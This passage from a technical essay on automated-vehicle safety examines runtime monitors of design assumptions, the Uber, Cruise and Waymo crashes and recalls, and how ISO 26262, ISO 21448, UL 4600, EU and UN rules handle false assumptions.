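The proven limits on the calibration error hold only for two assumptions, under conditions that include a form of independence. A real car involves many more assumptions. If 20 independent assumptions each have a confidence of 99%, the product is about 82%, so an alarm set to trigger below 90% would stay on permanently.

### A hospital robot and a speedometer

In his dissertation at Clausthal University of Technology, *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, Aniculăesei (2024) builds monitors into the development process from the start. Engineers write assumptions about the environment next to the safety requirements and verify formal models of the system and its environment together. They then derive a monitor from each assumption by replacing the modelled quantity with an observed one.

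A mobile robot may calculate its safety distance on the assumption that no obstacle moves faster than a certain speed. A monitor stores the highest obstacle speed the robot has observed and compares it with the assumed maximum. Before release, testers deliberately move obstacles faster than that maximum and check that the monitor raises an alarm. Because the stored speed never falls, one fast obstacle invalidates the assumption for the rest of the run. This is useful for validation, but a robot that has to resume work would need a way to reset the monitor.

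A monitor of the safety requirement itself would instead check whether the robot stands still when an obstacle comes too close, and could report a violation only after it had happened. If the assumption monitor raises an alarm, the robot may still be safe, but Aniculăesei holds that the earlier proof no longer supports any conclusion about whether it is.

She tested the approach in a corridor of the Katharinenhospital in Stuttgart, where a robot carried medical materials and project staff stood in for nurses and visitors. The robot assumed a maximum obstacle speed of 0.2, presumably in metres per second. In nine test cases with ten runs each, the actual maximum speed was 0.2, 0.25 or 0.3, and the range of the robot's sensors varied from 1.2 to 1.6.

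When the assumption held, the robot never violated its safety requirement. When obstacles moved faster than assumed, it violated the requirement in seven of the eight test cases, and more often at 0.3 than at 0.25. The exception was the case with the longest sensor range, which had no violations even though obstacles reached 0.3. However, a longer range did not help in every comparison.

The trial is small, and ten runs without a violation are compatible, at the 95% level, with a violation rate of up to 26%. The speeds, if they are in metres per second, are also far below walking pace. The observed maximum equalled the true one in every test case, so the trial shows what happens when the assumption is false, but not how reliably a monitor with imperfect sensors would detect that.

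Aniculăesei's other case study, carried out with a carmaker, is about a function that estimates a car's speed for the dashboard. At actual speeds of 50 to 120 km/h, the display must never show less than the true speed or more than 5 km/h above it. The function calculates speed from wheel rotation, so it needs the tyres' circumference, which can be anywhere between 2,118 and 2,293 millimetres. If the function used the largest value when the tyres had the smallest, the display would show 108 km/h at a true speed of 100 km/h. The function therefore estimates the circumference using satellite positioning, which relies on the assumption that the positioning error is small.

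Aniculăesei defines a monitor for this assumption and tests it in a smooth driving scenario and a more dynamic one. The assumption can fail near tall buildings, for example. But the monitor relies on the satellite receiver's own estimate of its error. If reflected signals make both the position and the error estimate wrong, the monitor may not detect the failure. A second source of position data would come closer to the independence that Poddey and colleagues demand.

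Her monitors raise an alarm but do not change what the system does. She leaves recovery and degradation outside the scope of the dissertation.

### Assumptions that no monitor covers

All these methods require someone to have identified the assumption. Nobody will build a monitor for the radar's angle, for example, unless they suspect that it matters. A broad check, such as whether the car has driven through a spot where its system reported a vehicle, can catch some causes that nobody listed, but only if they produce an effect that the check covers.

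Detectors for unusual inputs don't need a list of assumptions. They compare an input, such as a camera image, with those used in training. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that the detectors' output often has no direct connection to safety. Flagging an image of a stop sign as unfamiliar doesn't show how far a guarantee against collisions still holds.

Other assumptions are known but hard to observe. The radar brake relies on an assumption about how quickly other drivers react, but its sensors can't measure whether the driver ahead is tired. Tyre grip is observable only when the car uses most of it, so a driver who always brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared won't discover that the road allows no more than 3.

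### False alarms

An alarm can be false because the assumption actually holds, or because it is broken without any danger. In experiments by Ruchkin and colleagues, the mountain car still reached its goal in 18% of the runs with broken assumptions, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. In the earlier worked case, one break in 50 led to false braking, so 98% of correctly detected breaks would have been harmless.

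Suppose a monitor for that case detects 99% of the breaks and raises one false alarm every 100 hours. In 100,000 hours of driving, it would raise about 99 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Without the monitor, the car would have braked falsely only twice in that time. If the car stopped at each alarm, the monitor would cause over 1,000 needless stops to prevent two false brakings. If the emergency brake switched off for an hour at each alarm, the car would be without it for about 1% of its driving time. Switching the brake off might be acceptable, depending on how often it prevents a crash.

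Checks on assumptions about frequencies are especially prone to false alarms. In Aniculăesei's simulated robot example, the assumption is that at most 1% of an obstacle's lane decisions are illegal lane changes, and a monitor compares the observed share with this limit. Even if the true share is exactly 1% and the decisions are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least two of 100 decisions are illegal changes, which would raise an alarm. If the monitor checks after every decision, a single illegal change among the first 99 raises an alarm, and the chance of that is 63%. Waiting for all 100 decisions reduces false alarms, but the monitor would then miss a true share of 3% about one time in five.

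Narrow assumptions make the proof easier, but they also cause more alarms because the system often operates outside them. Ruchkin and colleagues note that if engineers had verified a system only for perfect sensors, a monitor would reject the model almost all the time.

### Late warnings

In the ModelPlex example, the monitor detects the wet road after half a second of braking. If the car began to brake 45 metres from the obstacle, it is now about 35 metres away and travelling at 18.5 metres per second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 57 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 41 km/h. The alarm is correct, but no braking command can prevent the collision.

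ModelPlex can also check in advance whether the car would remain safe if its motion deviated from the model by a limited amount. This helps only if the engineers chose a large enough limit. To allow for braking at 3 instead of 5 metres per second squared, the car would have to start braking about 77 metres from the obstacle instead of 50, which would make it needlessly cautious on dry roads. A rain sensor could trigger the longer distance only when the road is likely to be wet, but the engineers would then also be assuming that rain is the reason for poor grip, which would be wrong on a clear morning with ice on the road.

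Poddey and colleagues list observation across connected fleets as one source of evidence after release. A warning that comes too late for one car may still help others. For example, if the first car to brake on an icy bend reports the poor grip, the cars behind it can slow down before they reach the ice.

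## What have accidents and recalls shown?

Readers can use reports on automated vehicle failures to check how well the distinction between false assumptions and faulty software works in practice. Accident investigators publish some of these reports, and manufacturers file others with NHTSA when they recall a vehicle. Investigators and manufacturers do not use the term "deduction model" in the reports, and they rarely state which assumption failed, so readers have to infer it from what the vehicle did.

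### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

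| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
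| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow it. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were not at a crossing. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's previous positions.

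The system's discarding of the woman's earlier positions probably explains more of the failure than the design's lack of consideration for jaywalkers, which the NTSB stresses. The sensors followed her for more than four seconds as she crossed, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her and had to start tracking her path again. It never classified her as a pedestrian, so its rule about pedestrians never applied. If it had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted from her movement alone that she would cross.

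As far as the records show, the system worked as designed. It reported no sensor or system failure. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it was concerned about needless emergency manoeuvres, the same hazard as in the radar-brake example. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking played a part. After the delay, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed not to do so when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

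The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, gives the impact speed if the car had begun to brake as soon as it recognised the emergency. It would have been about 56 km/h under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, and about 37 km/h with the less restrictive limit on sudden braking that Uber adopted later. The wrong predictions contributed far more to the collision than the delay in braking did, because the car was 107 metres away when the radar first detected her and could have stopped in about 40 metres even under the original limits.

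#### What Uber could have checked

Uber already had evidence against its assumption about pedestrians. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road where there was no crossing, and the company trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Engineers could have tested the automated system with the same dummies. They might have needed to add a bicycle, because the system could have recognised a dummy without one as a pedestrian throughout and predicted its path correctly.

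The delay also relied on the assumption that the operator was watching the road. She had spent 34% of the driving time before the crash looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Uber recorded its operators on camera, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it had identified 18 who broke its phone rules. Engineers could have used such recordings to estimate how often operators looked away. But Uber made only infrequent spot checks, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

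Counting collisions on the road would have been much less useful. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need to drive about 500 times that far to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A count of collisions would also have missed failures where the operator braked in time.

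After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's previous positions when its class changed and treated crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian. Uber also removed the delay and let the car brake hard to soften a collision. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation tested a whole new software version, so it doesn't show which change caused the earlier braking.

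Uber also stopped switching off the Volvo's built-in emergency brake during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The brake had been developed separately and did not depend on Uber's predictions, so it had the kind of independence that Poddey and colleagues want from a monitor.

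### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on several features, including who was involved and which part of the car was hit. In some cases the car stayed where it was, and in many others it pulled over to get out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this collision as lateral, so it commanded the car to pull over.

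*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains the mistake using an investigation by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. The software inferred the point of impact from where it had tracked objects just before the collision. But the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar, a laser sensor, so the tracked position was wrong. The design relied on the assumption that the last tracked position shows where an object hit the car and, in effect, that nobody would be under the car after a side impact.

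Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman cites the case as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. Whether an engineer would call this error a fault or a false assumption depends on whether they regard the map as a component or as a set of claims about the road. Koopman says that map errors are inevitable and the system has to cope with them.

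The first impact involved other assumptions. Koopman's timeline shows that the Cruise car accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian for only part of the sequence. Exponent, whose investigation the timeline draws on, concluded that the car had done all three accurately, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its predictions for the pedestrian and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. It stopped tracking her reliably two seconds before impact. Braking when she entered the Cruise car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact.

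#### How rare the failure was

After the crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released, the crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. At the estimated rates, a fleet has a 61 to 95% chance of covering five million miles without such a collision. Cruise could therefore have learned little about this danger from its clean record, and would have needed 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate.

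Cruise made its estimate by searching its past driving data and simulating comparable situations, which took about three weeks. It could have done similar work before the crash if someone had asked what the car would do with a person low on the ground in front of it. A track test with a dummy in that position would have checked the assumption directly. An ordinary simulation might have missed the problem unless it reproduced the lidar's blind spot.

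A broad monitor limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian made one of the car's wheels spin, and the car responded to the slip by slowing to a stop, although it never recognised that a person was underneath. Without this check, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Even so, the car stopped late, almost nine seconds after the impact.

Cruise paused its driverless operations and recalled 950 driving systems. It says the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a collision with a pedestrian. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. A rule to wait would make safety depend less on correctly identifying which part of the car was hit, although the software would still have to recognise that the car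 might have hit a person.

### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving in the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane beside it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) gives Waymo's account of the defect. The truck was pulling the pickup backwards with the pickup's front wheels turned to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle instead of following in line. In such cases the software could wrongly predict where the towed vehicle would go. Waymo attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The software probably assumed either that a towed vehicle follows the one in front or that a vehicle moves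 in the direction it points, but Waymo does not say which. The field for the cause of the defect contains only "not reported", so it is unclear whether the software met its specification.

Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", without giving a figure. If that is right, a road test would probably have missed it. Engineers could instead have searched recordings for vehicles moving in a different direction from the one they faced, or hired a tow truck and staged the situation. In April 2023 Cruise, a competitor, had recalled 300 vehicles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023) for a defect that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes as a possible error in predicting the movement of articulated vehicles. A tow truck with a pickup is not quite an articulated vehicle, but the recall was a reason to check how the software handled any two vehicles joined together.

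Both cars had the same systematic weakness, so the collisions were not independent, and engineers should count the unusual pickup truck only once when they estimate how often this situation occurs. When they estimate the harm, they must count both collisions, because several cars in a large fleet can pass the same hazard before anyone intervenes. Waymo began updating the software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

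### School buses and a software update

US drivers generally have to wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the way.

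The feature already existed, and the problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Of the cases described here, this one comes closest to an implementation failure. The designers knew that a car must wait for a school bus, and neither the law nor the behaviour of school buses had changed.

Even so, the Waymo fault was probably more than a programming mistake. Waymo changed the system so that it no longer put clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus. If the only problem had been a mistake in the new prediction method, correcting that mistake might have been enough. The older design seems to have been safe only as long as the prediction component did not report that a waiting car was in the bus's way, which was an assumption about another part of the software, not about the road. None of these cases is a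 plain component failure, such as a broken sensor.

Checking only the assumptions about school buses would not have revealed the error. Engineers needed to test the new release as a whole, with a bus that kept its lights flashing long enough, and to continue the test after the car stopped, because the error happened then. Under the zero-failure bound, 300 representative encounters without an error would imply a failure rate of at most about 1% per encounter. The recall report does not give the actual rate, so it is unclear whether 300 encounters would have been enough to reveal the error.

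Monitoring in service revealed the problem. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. The company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. No collision resulted, so the company would not have found the error from its crash statistics alone.

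Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the defect. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The two figures are not directly comparable, and some of the 19 passes may have had other causes. The NTSB later began investigating an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar ones involving school buses in Austin. That incident happened about two months after the update, so either the update did not fully solve the problem or the incident had another cause. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it announced the investigation.

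A more recent Waymo recall also concerns how cars respond to a hazard they may have detected correctly. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Tests of flood detection alone would not have revealed this problem.

### Limits of the evidence

These cases became public because someone was hurt, a vehicle was damaged or a car broke the law in view of others. NHTSA notes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that it opened its school-bus investigation in response to media reports. Such records do not include false assumptions that never caused visible trouble or errors that engineers corrected before release.

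The cases therefore can't show how common each kind of error is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of designs starts with 100 dangerous programming errors and 100 dangerous false assumptions. Verification removes 95 of the programming errors, and validation removes 60 of the false assumptions. If the remaining errors are equally likely to cause accidents, false assumptions will cause eight times as many accidents as programming errors. Verification prevented most of the accidents that programming errors would have caused, but a reader of the accident reports might conclude that it matters little.

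The reports also name several causes, so an account that mentions only the false assumptions leaves out much of what investigators found. How the causes are ranked depends on the investigators' purpose. In the Tempe case, the NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The system's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path appears in a separate finding about how Uber managed risk.

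Most of the evidence about the recalls comes from the manufacturers, who have legal and commercial reasons to word their reports carefully. They also decide how much to disclose about the design. Without the specification, outsiders often can't tell whether the software departed from it or the specification was inadequate.

Hindsight makes the failed assumption look more obvious than it was. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the expectation that the car should have tracked the pedestrian through the crash an "insane hypothetical". Few engineers would have listed the exact sequence in advance, with another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane and the lidar no longer detecting her. The more general assumption that the car can locate a person after hitting them is much easier to question beforehand, though an engineer would also have to question hundreds of other general assumptions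 that never lead to an accident. The Tempe case offers better evidence of what people knew at the time, because Uber was already training its operators to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

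## What do safety standards require for each model?

Investigators of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes found no failed component, so engineers who looked only for faults would have had little to correct. Since 2012, standards bodies and regulators have added requirements for the assumptions behind a design. Spanfelner and colleagues based their 2012 proposal on the deduction model and the technical system model. The standards and regulations divide the subject differently, so matching their requirements to the two models requires interpretation. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, while type-approval rules determine whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle.

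### ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. Engineers who follow it work down from hazards to components.

1. They identify hazardous events and write a safety goal for each.
2. They give each goal an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it.
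3. They write a functional safety concept, which states what the system must do to achieve the goals.
4. They write a technical safety concept, which states how hardware and software will do it.
5. They derive detailed requirements for the hardware and the software.

Each level is the specification for the next, and engineers verify that the lower level adds no behaviour and contradicts none that the upper level defines. The standard supports this work thoroughly.

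The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, such failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. Spanfelner and colleagues see these targets as a way to deal with an incomplete model, because nobody can know the state of every chip in every car and engineers use a probability instead. The researchers found nothing comparable for incomplete models of traffic.

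In the invented drink-can example, one needless stop in 10 million kilometres, at an average of 50 km/h, is one in 200,000 hours. That rate is 500 times the ASIL D limit for hardware failures. A needless stop may not be rated ASIL D, but a team could meet its hardware target without ever calculating how often needless stops occur.

ISO 26262 requires a *safety validation*, in which engineers show by examination and tests that the safety goals are sufficient and that the vehicle achieves them. A car that brakes for cans doesn't achieve its safety goal, so on a plain reading the validation also covers false assumptions. Poddey and colleagues therefore think the standard poses the whole problem but helps to solve only part of it. In their view it poses the whole problem because it defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or as unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". But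 engineers must get an adequate description of the system and its surroundings from elsewhere, because the standard has no method for producing one.

### The disagreement over scope

The standard's first edition excluded nominal performance, and Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition to include it. They argued that almost every function has functional insufficiencies, so excluding them consistently would mean excluding the airbag and stability control too, which would make the standard "largely useless and inapplicable".

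Two of the six people who wrote the 2012 paper later co-wrote a handbook chapter that treats functional insufficiencies as outside the scope of ISO 26262 and discusses them separately. They may not have changed their minds, since the paper concerns what the next edition should cover and the chapter describes the edition then in force. ISO kept the exclusion in the 2018 edition and covered functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448.

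The 2012 argument proves less than claimed. Checks on chips and code prevent accidents even if a different document covers the assumptions. A better objection to the split is that it makes risks harder to add up. People in a rear-end collision are hurt just as badly whether a faulty chip or a can caused the car to stop. If society accepts one needless stop in 10 million hours and the teams working to each standard both use the whole allowance, the car will make two needless stops in that time.

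### The 2012 proposal

Spanfelner and colleagues considered four ways of handling insufficient models. Ignoring them seemed the worst, because the resulting risks can be as serious as those from faults. Alternatively, each company could devise its own solution. This may be unavoidable for an entirely new technology, but it wouldn't help a company facing a liability claim, and nobody could compare different companies' products.

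Companies could also borrow a standard from another field. For example, IEC 61496-4-2 covers camera-based devices that protect people from machinery and defines an approach to recognising people in a factory. Spanfelner and colleagues knew of no such standard that would work for cars without changes. They preferred to keep ISO 26262 for everything engineers can specify fully and to add methods from other standards for the rest, in line with how ISO 26262 treats hardware failures.

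The proposed extension of ISO 26262 would change one of the standard's principles. The standard requires safety by design, which in this case would mean eliminating the insufficiencies. Since nobody can do that, a company would instead have to show that the remaining risk is small enough. IEC 61508 sets a precedent by applying the idea of residual risk well beyond hardware, including in the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers would also have to accept some failures in their tests.

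The arithmetic is the same as for the can, but the proposal also assigns responsibilities. The company would define the tests, explain why they are convincing, qualify the test methods and monitor the vehicles after release. If violations in the field exceeded the estimated rate, the system would have missed its design goals.

This gives the company a lot of freedom. It chooses the tests and, at first, the accepted rate, while an outside assessor judges only its testing process. A careful process can still leave out cans if nobody thinks of them. Field observation is the only part of the proposal that doesn't depend on the company's foresight, and it starts only once customers are driving the car.

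### ISO 21448

ISO published a preliminary specification for the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Like Burton's causal model, the standard separates an insufficiency, which is always present, from the triggering condition that activates it, such as a can lying in the lane at the wrong angle.

Engineers specify the function, identify its hazards, search for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and change the design where necessary. They then evaluate the system in known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, for instance through long test drives, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The search for insufficiencies resembles the assumption route, and the search for unknown scenarios resembles a system test. A team following the standard therefore needs some evidence of both kinds, whereas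 Spanfelner and colleagues would have accepted either kind alone.

#### Two kinds of insufficiency and two models

ISO calls gaps in the specification *insufficiencies of specification* and limits of technical capability *performance insufficiencies*. These categories don't correspond exactly to problems with the deduction model and the technical system model, respectively.

| Case | Category in ISO 21448 | Is an assumption false? | Does the system act wrongly? |
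|---|---|---|---|
| The specification says to brake for vehicle-type reflections, and a can produces one | Insufficiency of specification | Yes | Yes |
| The specification says to brake only for vehicles, and the radar cannot tell a can from a car | Performance insufficiency | Yes | Yes |
| An airbag opens at a pothole, at a rate the designers predicted correctly | Performance insufficiency | No | Yes |
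| A programming mistake triggers the brake | None: ISO 26262 applies | No | Yes |

The cars in the two can examples may be identical. The same stop falls into a different category only because the specification is worded differently. Both teams relied on the false assumption that anything that reflects like a car is a car, but the distinction is still useful in practice because one team has to rewrite a requirement and the other needs a better sensor.

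The airbag example shows a performance insufficiency without a false assumption, because the designers knew that their threshold would sometimes be wrong and correctly estimated how often. All four cases appear in the technical system model, which contains every wrong action whatever its cause.

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a driver may stop watching the road because the car has an emergency brake, even when the specification is complete and the sensors perform well. The assumption that drivers stay attentive belongs to the deduction model, but its failure is not in itself an insufficiency of the specification or of performance.

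#### Criticism of the early version

Poddey and colleagues reviewed the preliminary specification while ISO was still preparing it. They welcomed its repeated cycle of analysis and redesign, but warned engineers not to use it merely to collect triggering events. A triggering event is an example that exposes an insufficiency, and the aim should be to cover the assumptions. For example, a team could record a thousand cans that reflect like a car without looking for other objects that do the same.

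They also criticised its focus on driver assistance, where a human supervises the system and statistical methods play a large part. They found that it offers little support for discovering dangerous behaviour missing from the designers' models, and thought any extension to more complex systems should include ongoing validation after release.

The 2022 standard partly addresses this. It applies to driving automation levels 1 to 5 and has a separate clause on activities during operation. Its definitions tie each triggering condition to an insufficiency, which makes it harder to treat collecting events as an end in itself. But engineers must still argue that their search for unknown scenarios was long and varied enough, and no standard can supply a representative sample of an open environment.

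In the Karlsruhe dissertation *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, Erz (2026) also identifies structural gaps in the current standards. Erz proposes to fill them by adding an operational concept, a definition of the operational design domain, scenario-based analyses and legal requirements to the safety life cycle.

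### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a preliminary specification that supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for components that use AI. Under the part most relevant here, developers must set safety requirements for their data sets, analyse how a data set could fall short, and check it against the requirements. For a pedestrian detector, they might require images of wheelchair users at dusk and then count how many the data set contains.

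This puts part of the missing specification into a document that a colleague can challenge. It doesn't reveal the assumptions a network forms in training, so developers also need to test the trained component and take measures to maintain safety in operation.

UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard requires the manufacturer to write a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and to have it independently assessed. It doesn't prescribe a road test or a pass mark. It includes long lists of topics that the case must address, which help a team notice what it has forgotten.

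In a safety case, an assumption becomes a claim that needs evidence. For the radar brake, one claim might be that at most one in 50 cans reflects radar like a car, and the evidence might be measurements from a test track. UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with a threshold that show whether a claim still holds. The manufacturer could count how often its cars drive over a spot where the radar reported a vehicle. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo's engineers found their school-bus error through a similar signal.

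A narrower standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model should include, without setting their values.

### The EU type-approval rule

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It can apply to a robotaxi, but not to an emergency brake in a car with a human driver.

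The regulation defines two kinds of safety. *Functional safety* concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. *Operational safety* concerns hazards that arise without a system fault, from causes such as false or missed detections, fog, shadows and foreseeable human mistakes. A manufacturer needs both for a single approval, which comes close to what Spanfelner and colleagues wanted from ISO 26262.

Authorities or their technical services assess whether the vehicle meets performance requirements and passes tests. The Commission did not consider tests sufficient for such complex systems, so manufacturers must also document that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. They describe the operational design domain, the acceptance criteria and how they selected the scenarios. Authorities also assess the manufacturers' results, including whether their simulations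 are credible.

The scenarios must include "critical" ones, which the regulation defines partly as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Manufacturers can select only conditions that somebody has thought of, so the scenarios can't cover every unexpected condition. After approval, manufacturers must collect and report data on safety in use, which may reveal some of the conditions they missed.

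The regulation is in force. The Commission has amended it since 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved identical rules for automated driving under two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 treaty will accept each other's approvals without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. The rules do not cover driver assistance.

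The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) still called it draft Regulation No. 185 in a treaty notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027.

The version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation, or give written notice of why it can't. The US vote for the regulation therefore doesn't by itself change what a US manufacturer must do.

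#### What manufacturers must show

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after release. The main document is again a safety case. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the legal blog Inside Global Tech, notes that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures, unlike the US braking standard with its steel plate test. Each manufacturer can therefore match its tests to its sensors, which Spanfelner and colleagues thought necessary.

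The evidence comes from test tracks, real roads and simulation. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as requiring manufacturers to understand the limits of their simulations and allowing authorities to demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. An authority could therefore ask for a track test with a can that the manufacturer had not planned, but only if someone at the authority thought of it.

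The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The EU regulation compares it with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. If that means the average vehicle, the EU standard is probably less demanding, because some drivers are drunk or distracted. Waymo's comparison uses average drivers. If, hypothetically, careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers, Waymo's 82% reduction would be only 64% when measured against careful drivers.

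Without fixed tests, two authorities could judge the same safety case differently, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient verdict would also be valid in the other countries. Regulators are therefore drafting guidance on evidence and interpretation. They expected to submit a refined version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that the working group behind the rules has asked for permission to prepare amendments to both versions of the rules.

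### Requirements by document

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Deduction model | Technical system model | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary; second edition 2018 | Assumes an adequate system description; gives no method | Verification, hardware targets, safety validation | Field observation |
| 2012 proposal | Proposal only | Validation of this model or of the implemented system | Verification, plus validation if the assumptions are not validated | Comparison with the estimated rate |
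| ISO 21448 | Voluntary; published 2022 | Search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Evaluation in known and unknown scenarios | Activities during operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary; preliminary specification 2024 | Requirements for data sets | Tests of AI components | Measures to maintain safety |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary; third edition 2023 | Evidence for the claims in the safety case | Evidence for the claims, without fixed tests | Safety performance indicators |
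| EU 2022/1426 | In force, amended | Safety concept and choice of scenarios | Official tests and the manufacturer's validation | Monitoring and reporting |
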